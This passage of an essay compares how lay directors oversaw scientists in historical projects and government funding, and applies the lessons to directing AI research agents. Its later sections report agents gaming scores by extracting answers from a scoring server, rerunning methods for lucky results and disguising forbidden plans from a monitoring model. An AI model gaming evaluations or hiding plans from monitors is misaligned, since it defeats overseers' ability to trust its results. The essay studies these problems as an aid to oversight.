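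An explosion was easier for Beria to judge, but he still wanted a witness to confirm that Kurchatov had not fooled him. After the first Soviet test in August 1949, he telephoned a physicist who had watched the American tests at Bikini Atoll and asked whether this one had looked the same.

Relying on espionage had drawbacks. The 1949 bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, although Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested successfully in 1951. Copying was safer for everyone who had to answer to Beria. Espionage on the hydrogen bomb was less reliable, since it described American designs that later failed, and it may have sent Soviet work in the wrong direction. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, attributes the project's success to espionage, outstanding physics research before the war, and the state's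 power to give the project whatever it needed.

A director of AI research agents can similarly check their work on past problems with known answers, but no known answer exists for aligning the first system at a new level of ability.

### Webb and the route to the Moon

James Webb, a lawyer who had been President Truman's budget director, ran NASA from 1961 to 1968. Unlike Groves, who took scientific advice and then decided himself, Webb shared the main decisions with Hugh Dryden, an aerodynamicist, and Robert Seamans, an engineer. A NASA monograph calls the three a "management triad".

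Their most disputed decision was how to reach the Moon. One plan sent a single huge rocket directly there. Another, Earth-orbit rendezvous, joined spacecraft together or refuelled them near Earth before the journey. The third, lunar-orbit rendezvous, kept the main spacecraft in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, argued for this third plan with little support for a long time, according to The Space Review's *Do we want to get to the Moon or not?*. NASA chose lunar-orbit rendezvous in the summer of 1962.

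President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought this was a mistake. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, describes how Wiesner and his colleague Nicholas Golovin found a table in NASA's papers that gave lunar-orbit rendezvous a higher probability of disaster than the other plans. Joseph Shea, who had led NASA's comparison, replied that the table contained an error and that his own office's figures showed the three plans to be about equally safe. Webb could not determine for himself whose numbers were right.

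He could not simply trust the outsiders either. Wiesner's panel of scientists included Lester Lees, a paid consultant to North American Aviation. That company was building the main spacecraft and disliked a plan in which its craft would never land on the Moon. Shea thought this was why Lees opposed it. The panel reported that its members had started out widely divided and ended up unanimous, which could mean that the evidence was strong or merely that they had persuaded one another.

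Webb conceded in July that the choice was tentative and had NASA study the alternatives again. Two contractors found that a direct flight with a crew of two was feasible, but that it was less likely to succeed and would land later. NASA estimated that switching plans would delay the programme by about ten months and cost perhaps $3 billion. Webb told Wiesner that he valued independent judgement, but that an agency with a job to do could not submit its decisions to it. In September the two men argued in front of Kennedy and a group of reporters at NASA's rocket centre in Huntsville, Alabama. Asked afterwards who would win, Kennedy said, "Webb's got all the money, and Jerry's only got me," according to American Spacecraft's *How do we go to the Moon?*.

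On 24 October Webb invited Wiesner to take any serious objection to the president. Kennedy was then dealing with the Cuban missile crisis, and Wiesner let the matter drop. Outside review had forced NASA to test its reasoning and defend it in public, but it did not settle the technical question. The dispute ended because Webb, who had formal authority, faced a deadline and Wiesner had run out of time.

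Shea also had instructions to use the comparison of routes to bring together the rival NASA centres in Huntsville and Houston, which would have to build the parts of whichever system won. The engineers in Huntsville had preferred Earth-orbit rendezvous, but their director, Wernher von Braun, endorsed lunar-orbit rendezvous that June. The people who had to carry out the plan had agreed to it, whether or not it was the best one.

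### The planning system of the Polaris missile

Polaris was the first American ballistic missile that a submarine could launch from under water. Rear Admiral William Raborn, a naval aviator, ran the programme, which became famous for a management tool called the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT. Planners using PERT draw a network of all the tasks in a project and make optimistic, most likely and pessimistic estimates of how long each will take. The usual formula gives the most likely estimate four times the weight of each of the others, so a task that might take 2, 4 or 12 weeks has an expected length of (2 + 4 × 4 + 12) / 6 = 5 weeks. A computer then finds the chain of tasks that will take longest, so managers know which delays would hold up the whole project.

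Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, found that PERT did at least as much to protect the programme from outside interference as to help manage it. In extracts from his interviews that appear in Laufer and Russell (2014), none of the contractors' executives said they had used PERT data, but many thought the navy's engineers had. The engineers thought the programme evaluators had used it. The evaluators pointed to the navy's representatives at the factories, who said it must have been someone else.

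The charts still protected the programme, because officials who might have interfered saw computers and precise schedules and left it alone. Sapolsky adds that the technical managers stopped resisting PERT once they realised the admiral only wanted to appear to use it. Some practitioners disagree that PERT was only for show. In PMI's *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management*, one recalls hearing that it had helped the programme control its subcontractors, and says that it improved planning at General Electric. PERT may well have been useful elsewhere, but that would not explain why Polaris succeeded.

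A board that regularly sees charts about its AI research agents could be in the same position as those outside officials. It could find out by asking which decisions anyone had changed because of the charts.

### Richter's fusion reactor

In 1948 Ronald Richter, an Austrian scientist with little research experience, told Argentina's president, Juan Perón, that he could produce almost unlimited power from nuclear fusion. Perón later said that Richter had explained all the secrets of nuclear physics to him in half an hour. Perón had reason to want a foreigner, because his government had driven more than 1,000 professors out of the universities and many of the country's physicists distrusted him. In an exchange of letters with fellow physicist Winterberg, Mayo argued that the affair would never have happened if the government had first asked qualified local scientists.

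Perón gave Richter a laboratory on Huemul Island. ITER's *Proyecto Huemul* puts the cost at nearly 250 million euros in today's money. On 16 February 1951 Richter reported that hydrogen fed into an electric arc had become hot enough for fusion, and he relied on a Geiger counter to confirm it. A technician warned that another measurement might be an error caused by an accidentally tilted photographic plate. Richter refused to repeat the run and ordered the reactor dismantled. A month later Perón announced the success to the world. Most foreign physicists didn't believe it, but neither they nor visiting reporters could inspect the apparatus.

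Colonel Enrique González, the first official in charge of the project, asked a panel of scientists for an opinion. They had grave doubts, and González resigned after a bitter argument with Richter. His successor in 1952, Pedro Iraolagoitía, was a naval pilot who had just commanded a flight to Antarctica. Puglisi (2015), in *Contraalmirante Pedro Eusebio Iraolagoitía*, writes that Iraolagoitía was no expert on nuclear matters but had learned physics and mathematics at the naval academy. He visited the island, concluded that Richter was trying to impress him with loud explosions, and organised further reviews. The government called home José Balseiro, a physicist working in Manchester, to take part.

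Luzuriaga (2005), in *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive*, explains that in the decisive review Balseiro used order-of-magnitude calculations, which are rough estimates meant to be right within a factor of about ten, to show that the method could not work. Such estimates can be conclusive when a method falls far enough short of what is needed. An electric arc typically reaches about 10,000 degrees, while a fusion reactor needs tens of millions, so an error of a factor of ten would not change the conclusion. In Chicago, an uncertainty of the same size had made it impossible for Groves to plan his factories.

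Calculations alone did not explain why the Geiger counter responded. Mario Bancora, an electrical engineer, watched Richter demonstrate the working device and recognised it as a "singing arc", a circuit that early radio engineers had used half a century earlier. It gives off strong electromagnetic disturbances that can set off a Geiger counter without any fusion. Adding hydrogen raises the frequency of the arc, which explained why the counter responded more strongly when Richter let hydrogen in. Bancora then built the same circuit in his own laboratory, with a Geiger counter 1.5 metres away, and got the same signal. Puglisi reports that Iraolagoitía also had Richter's experiment repeated twice at a navy school, which led to the same conclusion.

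Perón closed the project within months. Bancora's experiment was persuasive because a lay director could follow it. If the counter responds just as strongly to an arc that nobody believes is a fusion reactor, its response is not evidence of fusion. Directors of AI research agents could ask for similar tests. If an agent reports that a new training method reduces deception, a separate team could run the method without the ingredient that supposedly causes the reduction and see whether the score improves anyway.

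### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who became known in the late 1920s for vernalisation, which means moistening and chilling seed so that winter wheat can be sown in spring. He claimed that such treatments could change a plant's heredity. He also promised new grain varieties in about three years, while plant breeders said they needed ten or more. Soviet farming was in crisis after the state forced peasants into collective farms, and the country's leaders wanted the quicker solution.

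Much of Lysenko's evidence came from questionnaires that collective farms filled in, often without a proper comparison between treated and untreated fields. If a treatment lowered yields by 5 per cent, and soil and weather made yields vary between farms with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, a treated farm would still do better than an untreated one in about 43 per cent of pairs. An official who received only the favourable results would therefore see many of them, even though the treatment was harmful. A fair trial of 400 pairs would very likely reveal the harm, because the average loss would be about three and a half times the standard error.

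Soviet scientists knew how to run such trials, and in the 1930s plant breeders tested vernalisation over several years and found little average benefit. But criticism became dangerous. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited. Universities then stopped teaching genetics, and many geneticists lost their posts. A commission of scientists inspected Lysenko's experimental farm and published its criticisms of his methods only in 1965, after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also supported him, fell from power.

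Stalin treated physics differently from genetics. Some Soviet philosophers and physicists wanted to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as idealist, and they planned a 1949 conference modelled on the one that had destroyed Soviet genetics, but the authorities cancelled it. According to a well-known account, Kurchatov told Beria that there would be no bomb without those theories. A bomb that failed to explode would have been much harder to explain away than a bad harvest, which officials could always blame on weather or sabotage.

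### Tests, experts, rivals and shared aims

| Project | Decisive physical test | Independent experts | Rival teams or routes | Shared aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Explosion, July 1945 | Advisers and review committees | Many | Strong, with fear of a German bomb |
| Soviet bomb | Explosion, August 1949 | Few, but stolen American results | Several routes to bomb material | Patriotism mixed with fear |
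| Apollo | Landing, July 1969 | Consulted and overruled | Compared mostly on paper | Strong |
| Polaris | Missile launches | Kept at a distance | Less important | Strong |
| Huemul | None | Kept away at first, decisive in 1952 | None | Perón assumed them |
| Lysenko | None that leaders accepted | Dismissed or arrested | Suppressed | Appeared strong |

All four successful projects ended in an event that the director could recognise without understanding the science, and neither failed project did. The column for experts is less consistent, since Apollo's leaders overruled them and Polaris's leaders kept them out. Independent experts seem to have mattered most where there was no such event. On Huemul Island, they exposed a false claim within months of gaining access to the apparatus. The leaders of Soviet agriculture had equally good experts but silenced them.

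Shared aims did not reliably protect the directors. Lysenko came from a peasant family, praised the Party and promised what it wanted, so Stalin had good reason to think that their aims agreed. If Richter sincerely believed in his reactor, he was confident but wrong, and Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out agents of that kind.

### Which projects needed the test

The uranium gun bomb was simple enough that the Americans dropped one on Hiroshima without a full test. The implosion bomb was not, so Groves reluctantly approved a test in the New Mexico desert despite the cost. Before it, the physicists at Los Alamos bet on the size of the explosion, and their guesses ran from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual figure was about 20,000 tons. Advisers, rival teams and a strong common purpose had produced a working bomb without getting the physicists to agree beforehand that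 it would work.

Smaller tests mattered too. If nobody had measured the reactor's plutonium in 1944, the laboratory could have kept developing a gun that was certain to fail. Engineers used the failures of early Polaris test missiles to correct the design.

The Soviets could probably have done without testing their bomb, because the Americans had already tested the design. In Apollo, the experts still disagreed when Webb chose lunar-orbit rendezvous, so without a flight he would have had only NASA's judgment against Wiesner's. The landing proved that the method worked, but it could not prove that the alternatives were worse, and Wiesner had never said that NASA's plan was impossible.

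Huemul is the only case in which reviewers reached a sound verdict without a final test, and that verdict was negative. They needed to find only one impossible step to rule the reactor out, but to approve a working reactor on paper they would have needed confidence in every step. For the same reason, favourable verdicts on AI safety are harder to confirm than criticisms. Alignment researchers also have no safe final test for a highly capable system.

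### Famous successes as evidence

Historians and managers have studied the Manhattan Project and Apollo closely because they succeeded. Laufer and Russell quote a critic, Stout, who says PERT became popular because people reasoned that Polaris used it and succeeded, so it must have helped. By the same reasoning, almost anything Groves did would seem worth copying. *Lost Roots* argues that the founding projects of modern project management succeeded partly by running trials in parallel, although the discipline later emphasised control and fixed phases.

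Groves committed to pursuing plutonium at full speed weeks before anyone had produced a chain reaction, and he skipped the usual pilot plants. Perón also built before he had proof. Richter's first large reactor was a concrete cylinder 12 metres wide, and Richter had it torn down because of a crack before it ran. If 100 directors gambled on an unproven route and ten succeeded, a reader who studied only those ten would see that all of them were bold and might conclude that boldness caused their success.

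Two failures are too few to correct for this, and they are also famous. Much less has been written about projects that used advisers, rival teams and careful reviews and still failed. Groves also had about $2 billion to spend, so he could fund several routes that disappointed him. The cases are better evidence of how a means of control can work or break down than of how often it does.

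## How governments direct the scientists they pay

The politicians who fund research usually cannot judge the science, and most publicly funded research produces no success as easy to recognise as an explosion or a Moon landing. In 1884 a commission of the United States Congress examined four agencies that mapped land and coasts and recorded the weather, at a cost of about $3 million a year. John Wesley Powell, who ran the Geological Survey, told the commission that no law could directly control such work, because researchers had to keep changing it as they learned more. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, considers it the central problem of science policy that scientists know things about the conduct of research that politicians do not.

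*Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy* (Guston, 1996) describes science policy as a problem of delegation. Voters choose representatives, representatives create and fund agencies, and agencies award grants to scientists. Each party in the middle of this chain is both the agent of the party above it and the principal of the party below. For example, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, answers to Congress and directs the laboratories it pays. AI companies have a similar chain when a board relies on a head of safety, who relies on a research team, which relies on AI research agents.

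### Honesty and productivity

Guston argues that a sponsor needs to know whether research is honest and whether it is productive. Dishonest research wastes other scientists' time and can make a drug or a safety regulation dangerous. Productive research adds to knowledge and often must also serve health, defence or the economy.

A sponsor may choose the wrong scientist, a problem economists call adverse selection. After the award, the scientist may do careless work or pursue something else, which economists call moral hazard. Guston's example is "bootstrapping", in which researchers use some of one project's money to explore another. A sponsor who prevented this would get the work it ordered but might lose some of the best ideas.

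For about three decades after the Second World War, American politicians and scientists tacitly agreed that the scientific community would be honest and productive if left to govern itself. The agreement began to break down in the late 1970s. Braun and Guston (2003), in *Principal–agent theory and research policy*, describe how Barend van der Meulen used game theory in 1998 to show why neither trust nor monitoring lasts. Some scientists will divert the money if the sponsor trusts them, but when the sponsor monitors them they comply, which makes the monitoring look wasteful.

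An example with invented numbers shows how the amount of misconduct can depend on the cost of monitoring rather than the size of the penalty. Suppose a scientist gains 10 by diverting a grant unnoticed and loses 40 if the sponsor is monitoring it. Monitoring a grant costs the sponsor 5 and saves 50 if the scientist has diverted it. If both sides act unpredictably, neither can gain by changing its behaviour once the sponsor monitors 20 per cent of grants and scientists divert 10 per cent. Raising the penalty to 90 lets the sponsor monitor half as often, but scientists still divert 10 per cent. If the work becomes harder to understand and monitoring costs 25, they divert 50 per cent.

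Sponsors and scientists usually deal with each other over more than one grant, which makes cooperation easier. Van der Meulen thought that peer review, agreement on goals, competition among scientists and a funding agency that balances the two sides could all make the relationship more stable. Guston puts more weight on what he calls boundary organisations, which work between politics and science and must satisfy both.

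One of Guston's examples is the Office of Research Integrity in the US health department. It oversees investigations of fabricated, falsified or plagiarised research, but universities do most of the investigating. Congress gets an office that answers for the honesty of the research, and scientists are mostly judged by people who know how research works. Scientists benefit from this because, as Guston notes, an unsupported claim in a journal may look like fraud to a congressional investigator and like mere speculation to a colleague. Such an office is stable because it is accountable to both sides, not because it is independent of them. AI research agents have no profession of their own that could fill the scientists' role in this arrangement.

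### What peer review can tell a sponsor

In peer review, a sponsor asks other scientists in the field to score proposals. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested how well this works, using more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among funded proposals, scores one standard deviation worse were followed by 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents. This held after they controlled for the applicant's publications, previous grants and institution, so reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals themselves.

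Individual scores are much less reliable. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH's process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. All 25 projects had eventually won funding, some only after revision, so the sample included no hopeless proposals on which reviewers could agree. Ferric Fang and colleagues (2016) found that, among NIH grants with scores in the best 20 per cent, the scores barely distinguished the more productive projects from the less productive. Panels may therefore be able to reject weak proposals without being able to rank strong ones, and a sponsor with limited money often needs to rank the strong ones.

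Citations are also an imperfect test of reviewers, because the people who review proposals and those who cite the results work in the same field. If they all accept a mistaken method, work that uses it can get both good review scores and many citations. Patents are closer to an outside check, but few projects lead to one.

### Programme managers

A sponsor can instead give an expert on its own staff the power to overrule reviewers. The American energy research agency ARPA-E recruits engineers and scientists as programme directors for a few years at a time. They read outside reviews but do not have to follow the average score. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied the agency's internal records and found that directors tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially those that at least one reviewer rated highly.

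Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 4 out of 5 each, and give another 5, 5 and 1. A sponsor who follows the averages would pick the first, which averages 4.0 to the second's 3.7. A programme director might pick the second because two experts think it could be excellent and the third may just dislike the approach. Picking the second suits an agency that wants a few large successes and can tolerate failures. Goldstein and Kearney's comparison shows what kind of project programme directors favour when they have this discretion, but not whether the chosen projects turned out better.

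ARPA-E's directors also follow projects closely after the award and can change milestones, schedules and budgets. How well they use this discretion depends on how well they know the field, so a lay director who copied the method would first have to hire someone who could use it. She would still be delegating the judgement, but to one expert instead of a panel.

### Audits, renewals and directed calls

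Audits suit a sponsor who does not understand the science, because anyone with the right training can check receipts and reports. According to Guston, the theorist Stephen Turner observed that politicians who cannot follow research often rely on substitutes such as financial accountability and personal trust. Statistics on publications are another substitute. Van der Meulen complained in *The Use of S&T Indicators in Science Policy* (1997) that people often promoted new indicators without understanding much about how officials make policy.

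Caswill's *Principals, agents and contracts* (2003) examined awards by nine funders in six countries and by one international funder. According to Braun and Guston's summary, funders rarely monitored their contracts, yet scientists hardly ever abused their freedom. The suggested explanation is that scientists want the next grant and that staff at the funders believe in giving researchers freedom. The finding is encouraging, but funders who rarely monitor contracts are also unlikely to find abuse.

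Most grants last for a fixed term, so the prospect of the next grant is a strong incentive. When the term ends, the sponsor can look at what the scientist produced and decide whether to pay for more. Short terms let the sponsor decide more often but discourage risky work, as the comparison of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with NIH suggested.

Sponsors who want work on a particular subject can issue a directed call, which invites proposals only on that subject. Scientists can respond by describing the work they already do in different terms. For example, a biologist who studies how cells repair their DNA might describe the same experiments as cancer research for one call and as research on ageing for the next, and both descriptions could be true. The sponsors would then have paid for research on their chosen subjects without changing what anyone studied.

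Shove's *Principals, agents and research programmes* (2003) looked at programmes run by Britain, the European Union and the European Science Foundation, and found that scientists moved between them and used them for their own ends. Shove concluded that principal-agent theory misses what happens when many scientists do this at once. Braun and Guston reply that the theory can explain it, because having many agents helps a principal only if they compete, and these scientists were cooperating. AI research agents rewarded for getting proposals accepted would have a strong incentive to learn their director's preferred vocabulary. She could check whether they were just relabelling their existing work by comparing the experiments they ran before and after she changed the topic.

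A funding agency may also come to side with the scientists it funds. Braun (1993), in *Who Governs Intermediary Agencies?*, compared agencies in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and found that they were drawn into "almost symbiotic" relationships with the people they funded. An agency needs scientists to apply, review and produce results it can show to politicians, so it has reason to protect them. Braun and Guston think that scientists' interests captured research councils after the war, and that by 2003 political interests were increasingly capturing them. Guston adds that the degree of capture varies between countries, and that NIH is a fully public body, unlike the semi-public European councils. In an AI company, the team that supervises AI research agents could come to defend them if its reputation depended on their output.

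### The 2025 executive order on grants

On 7 August 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop leaving grant decisions to peer reviewers. The White House's *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* requires each agency to have senior appointees, most of whom hold political posts, review new funding calls and awards for consistency with the agency's priorities and the national interest. Peer review may continue as advice, but appointees must not "routinely defer" to it. They must also review existing grants every year. Where the law allows, agencies must change the terms of grants so that they can end a grant "for convenience", for instance because it no longer fits their priorities.

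In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the order tells the people with formal authority to stop giving real authority to the experts. NIH's reviewers never had the formal right to decide. An institute's director makes the final decision after two levels of peer review and a discussion among programme staff (NIH, 2026). But about half of NIH's institutes had relied on paylines, or cutoff scores for funding, according to the scientific federation FASEB. NIH ended that practice (NIH, 2025), and its institute directors said the change made official what many of them already did.

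Some of the order's stated reasons concern honesty and productivity: research that other scientists could not reproduce, accusations of falsified data at Harvard and Stanford, spending on overheads, and an application process that favours institutions able to pay for expert help. Others concern the goals of the research, including objections to grants for diversity programmes and other subjects it describes as contrary to American interests. Supporters can argue that voters hold the government responsible for this spending, and that reviewers have an interest in keeping their own fields funded. Braun's findings about agencies and their scientists lend some support to that argument.

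Opponents answer that appointees lack the knowledge to judge the science and may reward political loyalty instead. Seger (2025), in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, calls the order an attempt to subvert peer review. In *Executive Order Targets Federal Grantmaking, Expands Political Oversight and Termination Authority* (2025), AERA, the education researchers' association, calls it an unprecedented attack on the role of experts.

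The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions, namely which subjects to fund and whether a particular experiment will work. An elected government can reasonably decide whether it wants more research on cancer or on energy, and an appointee does not need to be a biologist to apply that choice. An appointee is unlikely, though, to be able to tell from a proposal that its results will not be reproducible or that the applicant will invent data. The order calls for clear benchmarks and requires at least one expert to review each scientific grant, but paying other laboratories to repeat important experiments would address these problems more directly.

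The volume of work is another obstacle. NIH made 15,680 new and competing awards in the 2026 financial year, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from AAMC, the association of American medical schools. An appointee working 2,000 hours a year would need almost eight years to spend an hour on each. The order allows appointees to use designees, which adds another layer of delegation.

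In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a 412-page rule to carry out the order. Vergano (2026) reports in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* that the rule would also restrict international collaboration and spending on conferences. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the rule, warned that politically connected industries could gain a veto over research into the risks of their products. The proposal drew almost half a million responses and threats of lawsuits, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

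Congress has since barred the budget office from finalising the rule before 11 December 2026. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, a biologists' organisation that opposes the rule, reports that the National Science Foundation dropped provisions based only on the proposed rule, while other agencies are still writing parts of it into their own policies. In September the White House also considered giving the budget office discretion over NIH's grants. Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026) reports that the White House abandoned the plan after senior senators of both parties objected. *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (Lim, Everett and Talcott, 2026) reported that the plan could return in a new form.

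The order's effect on research is hard to isolate. NIH spent its full grants budget in both 2025 and 2026, but the number of grants fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to just under 58,500 in 2025 and about 56,600 in 2026. New and competing awards fell by 19 per cent in 2025, then recovered in 2026 to within 2 per cent of the 2024 figure. The slowdown began in February 2025, six months before the order. A government shutdown delayed awards that autumn, and NIH began paying for more projects in full at the start, which leaves less money for others in the same year. These figures show that funding became less predictable, but not how much the order contributed or whether appointees choose better or worse science.

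### Borrowing judgement about AI research

Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role to that of a funding body. A funding body can direct work it does not understand because peer review lets it rely on other experts' judgement. That judgement is useful only if the experts can recognise the applicant's errors, do not make the same errors themselves and gain nothing by approving bad work. Human reviewers only partly meet these conditions. They often come from rival laboratories and have reason to look for faults, but in psychology most of them shared the field's tolerance for small samples.

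Human researchers could review what AI research agents propose, as long as they can still follow it. There are too few of them to review everything, so a director will be tempted to use AI reviewers as well. The main danger is then that the reviewers' errors are correlated. Suppose each reviewer misses 40 per cent of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, three reviewers together will miss 6.4 per cent of the flaws, and five will miss about 1 per cent. If instead half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, three reviewers will miss about 21 per cent, and a hundred will still miss 20 per cent.

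Agreement could also mislead the director. When Pier's reviewers disagreed about an application, anyone comparing their scores could see that a single score was unreliable. Copies of one AI model might agree almost every time, even when they all miss the same flaw. A director who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would then have no warning of the flaw.

She could use reviewers from different developers, although their models may have been trained on much of the same text. She could also plant flaws in research reports and count how often two reviewers miss the same one. If each reviewer misses 40 per cent of the flaws and their errors are independent, they should both miss the same flaw about 16 per cent of the time. A much higher figure would show that the second reviewer adds little. The test covers only the kinds of flaw people already know how to plant.

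## What human direction adds to AI research agents

The studies of coaches, hospital chiefs and government funders are about people directing people, but in 2026 several teams compared AI research agents with human researchers. When the work could be scored reliably, the agents usually did better than the humans, and they were given little guidance on method. People still chose the problems and designed the scoring, and the agents did worse on open-ended work that needed judgement.

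### Weak teachers and strong students

If AI systems come to know more than people, people will have to train systems whose mistakes they cannot always correct. Researchers study this problem with two AI models. The weaker model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the stronger one learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do as well as it would if all the labels were right.

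Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine AI research agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. They scored each method by how much of the performance gap it recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

For example, suppose a teacher picks the better of two chatbot replies 60 per cent of the time, and the student would reach 80 per cent if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75 per cent recovers 0.75 of the gap.

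Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents had several advantages over the two researchers. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked to the scoring server, which let them fit their methods to the test. Even so, their best method worked on mathematics and coding problems that they had not used to develop it. Another worked on mathematics but not coding. When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

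The researchers gave the agents few instructions on how to work, because instructions had mostly made things worse in early trials. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence from idea to plan to full experiment rushed into expensive runs before testing the assumption behind them. Agents that started from a long list of specific ideas written by Claude also did badly.

Giving each agent a different, vaguely worded direction did help the group improve faster and finish with a higher score. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own outputs. Several directions that the researchers had expected to fail turned out well, so the benefit probably came from having the agents try different approaches rather than from the researchers' ability to pick promising ones.

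People were more important in keeping the agents from gaming the score. The agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so they could label answers without using the teacher. On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing their prediction on a single question, submitting everything again and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Tricks that relied on patterns in the mathematics and coding data even passed a test on unfamiliar data, because that data contained the same patterns.

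### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues took more precautions in their study of ten alignment failures. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time in a small model. Each agent read a survey of published research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and saw the score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

The score was the geometric mean of a method's progress on three to five benchmarks, which penalised neglect of any one of them. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the distance to a perfect score on three benchmarks, its geometric mean is 40 per cent, while the ordinary average is 57 per cent. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one benchmark secret from the agents,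 and made each agent describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, so that it could not adjust the explanation to fit the outcome.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the score on the secret benchmark. It did not do so reliably when the agents had only one benchmark to work on, so their success depended on people supplying several. The best methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost all audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke such behaviour.

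For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap and the human ideas closed 20 per cent. Those figures compare the best of many attempts by the agents with the average of single attempts by people. The agents' best method on deception did only 20 per cent better than the best human idea.

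The researchers also never saw how their ideas performed. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's general abilities. Some of the researchers might have fixed this after seeing one disappointing run. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

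To test whether human ideas helped the agents, the team launched 30 runs that each started from a human idea and 30 that did not. Agents in the first group had to try the idea faithfully before improving on it or dropping it. Both groups ended with similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although assigning different directions had helped in Wen and colleagues' study. That study used vague directions rather than specific ideas, and it also used different models.

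Every agent had read the survey of published research, so even the agents that weren't given a human idea had human ideas to work from. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods used one published technique. A director may gain little by adding her own favourite idea to what the field already knows, but the experiment does not show that agents could manage without that existing knowledge.

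### Targets, rules and cheating

In both studies, people directed the research mainly through decisions made before it began. They chose the failures and the models, tested the benchmarks, limited the training time and defined what counted as cheating. A poor decision could have made the search worthless. For instance, if nobody had required the models to keep their general abilities, an agent could have reduced harmful answers by making a model worse at answering anything. Chen and colleagues' check covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so the winning methods may have harmed other abilities.

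The rules also needed enforcing. Among the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, a monitoring model and a follow-up review found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. If chance makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 runs of one method will look almost 4 points better than the method really is. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model reviewing it. The team did not report any of the 39 methods as a success.

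A director who read 50 of the methods at random would have had about a 29 per cent chance of seeing no cheating, so she would have needed the monitor. But the monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and relied partly on their written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, though future models might not.

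### Choosing the next experiment

A director might expect to keep an advantage in choosing the next experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* by separating the choice of experiments from the programming. In each of eight AI research tasks, a person or a model described an experiment in words. A separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and sent back a report. The person or model then decided what to try next, until they had used 40 hours on one chip. The human and AI participants therefore had the same job of directing an AI system.

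Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, paid them to read up on the subject beforehand, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They compared how much computing time each participant needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 is twice as efficient as the expert.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The estimate is rough because it is based on only eight tasks, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models have become quicker at reaching a given result, with their efficiency doubling about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

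On problems like these, which were fixed in advance and returned a score soon after each experiment, a director who insists on picking every experiment may slow the research down. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to verify. They count choosing the problem as part of good research judgement but did not test it. They also barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, so they did not test whether an expert working with a model would have beaten the model alone.

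### Choosing the question

Models are less impressive when they choose what to study. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals from AI systems with the papers that human researchers in four areas of computer science published in 2026. The models identified the broad directions that people were pursuing, but were much worse at identifying the concrete approaches. The comparison measures agreement with the field, so a proposal better than anything published would score lower for being different.

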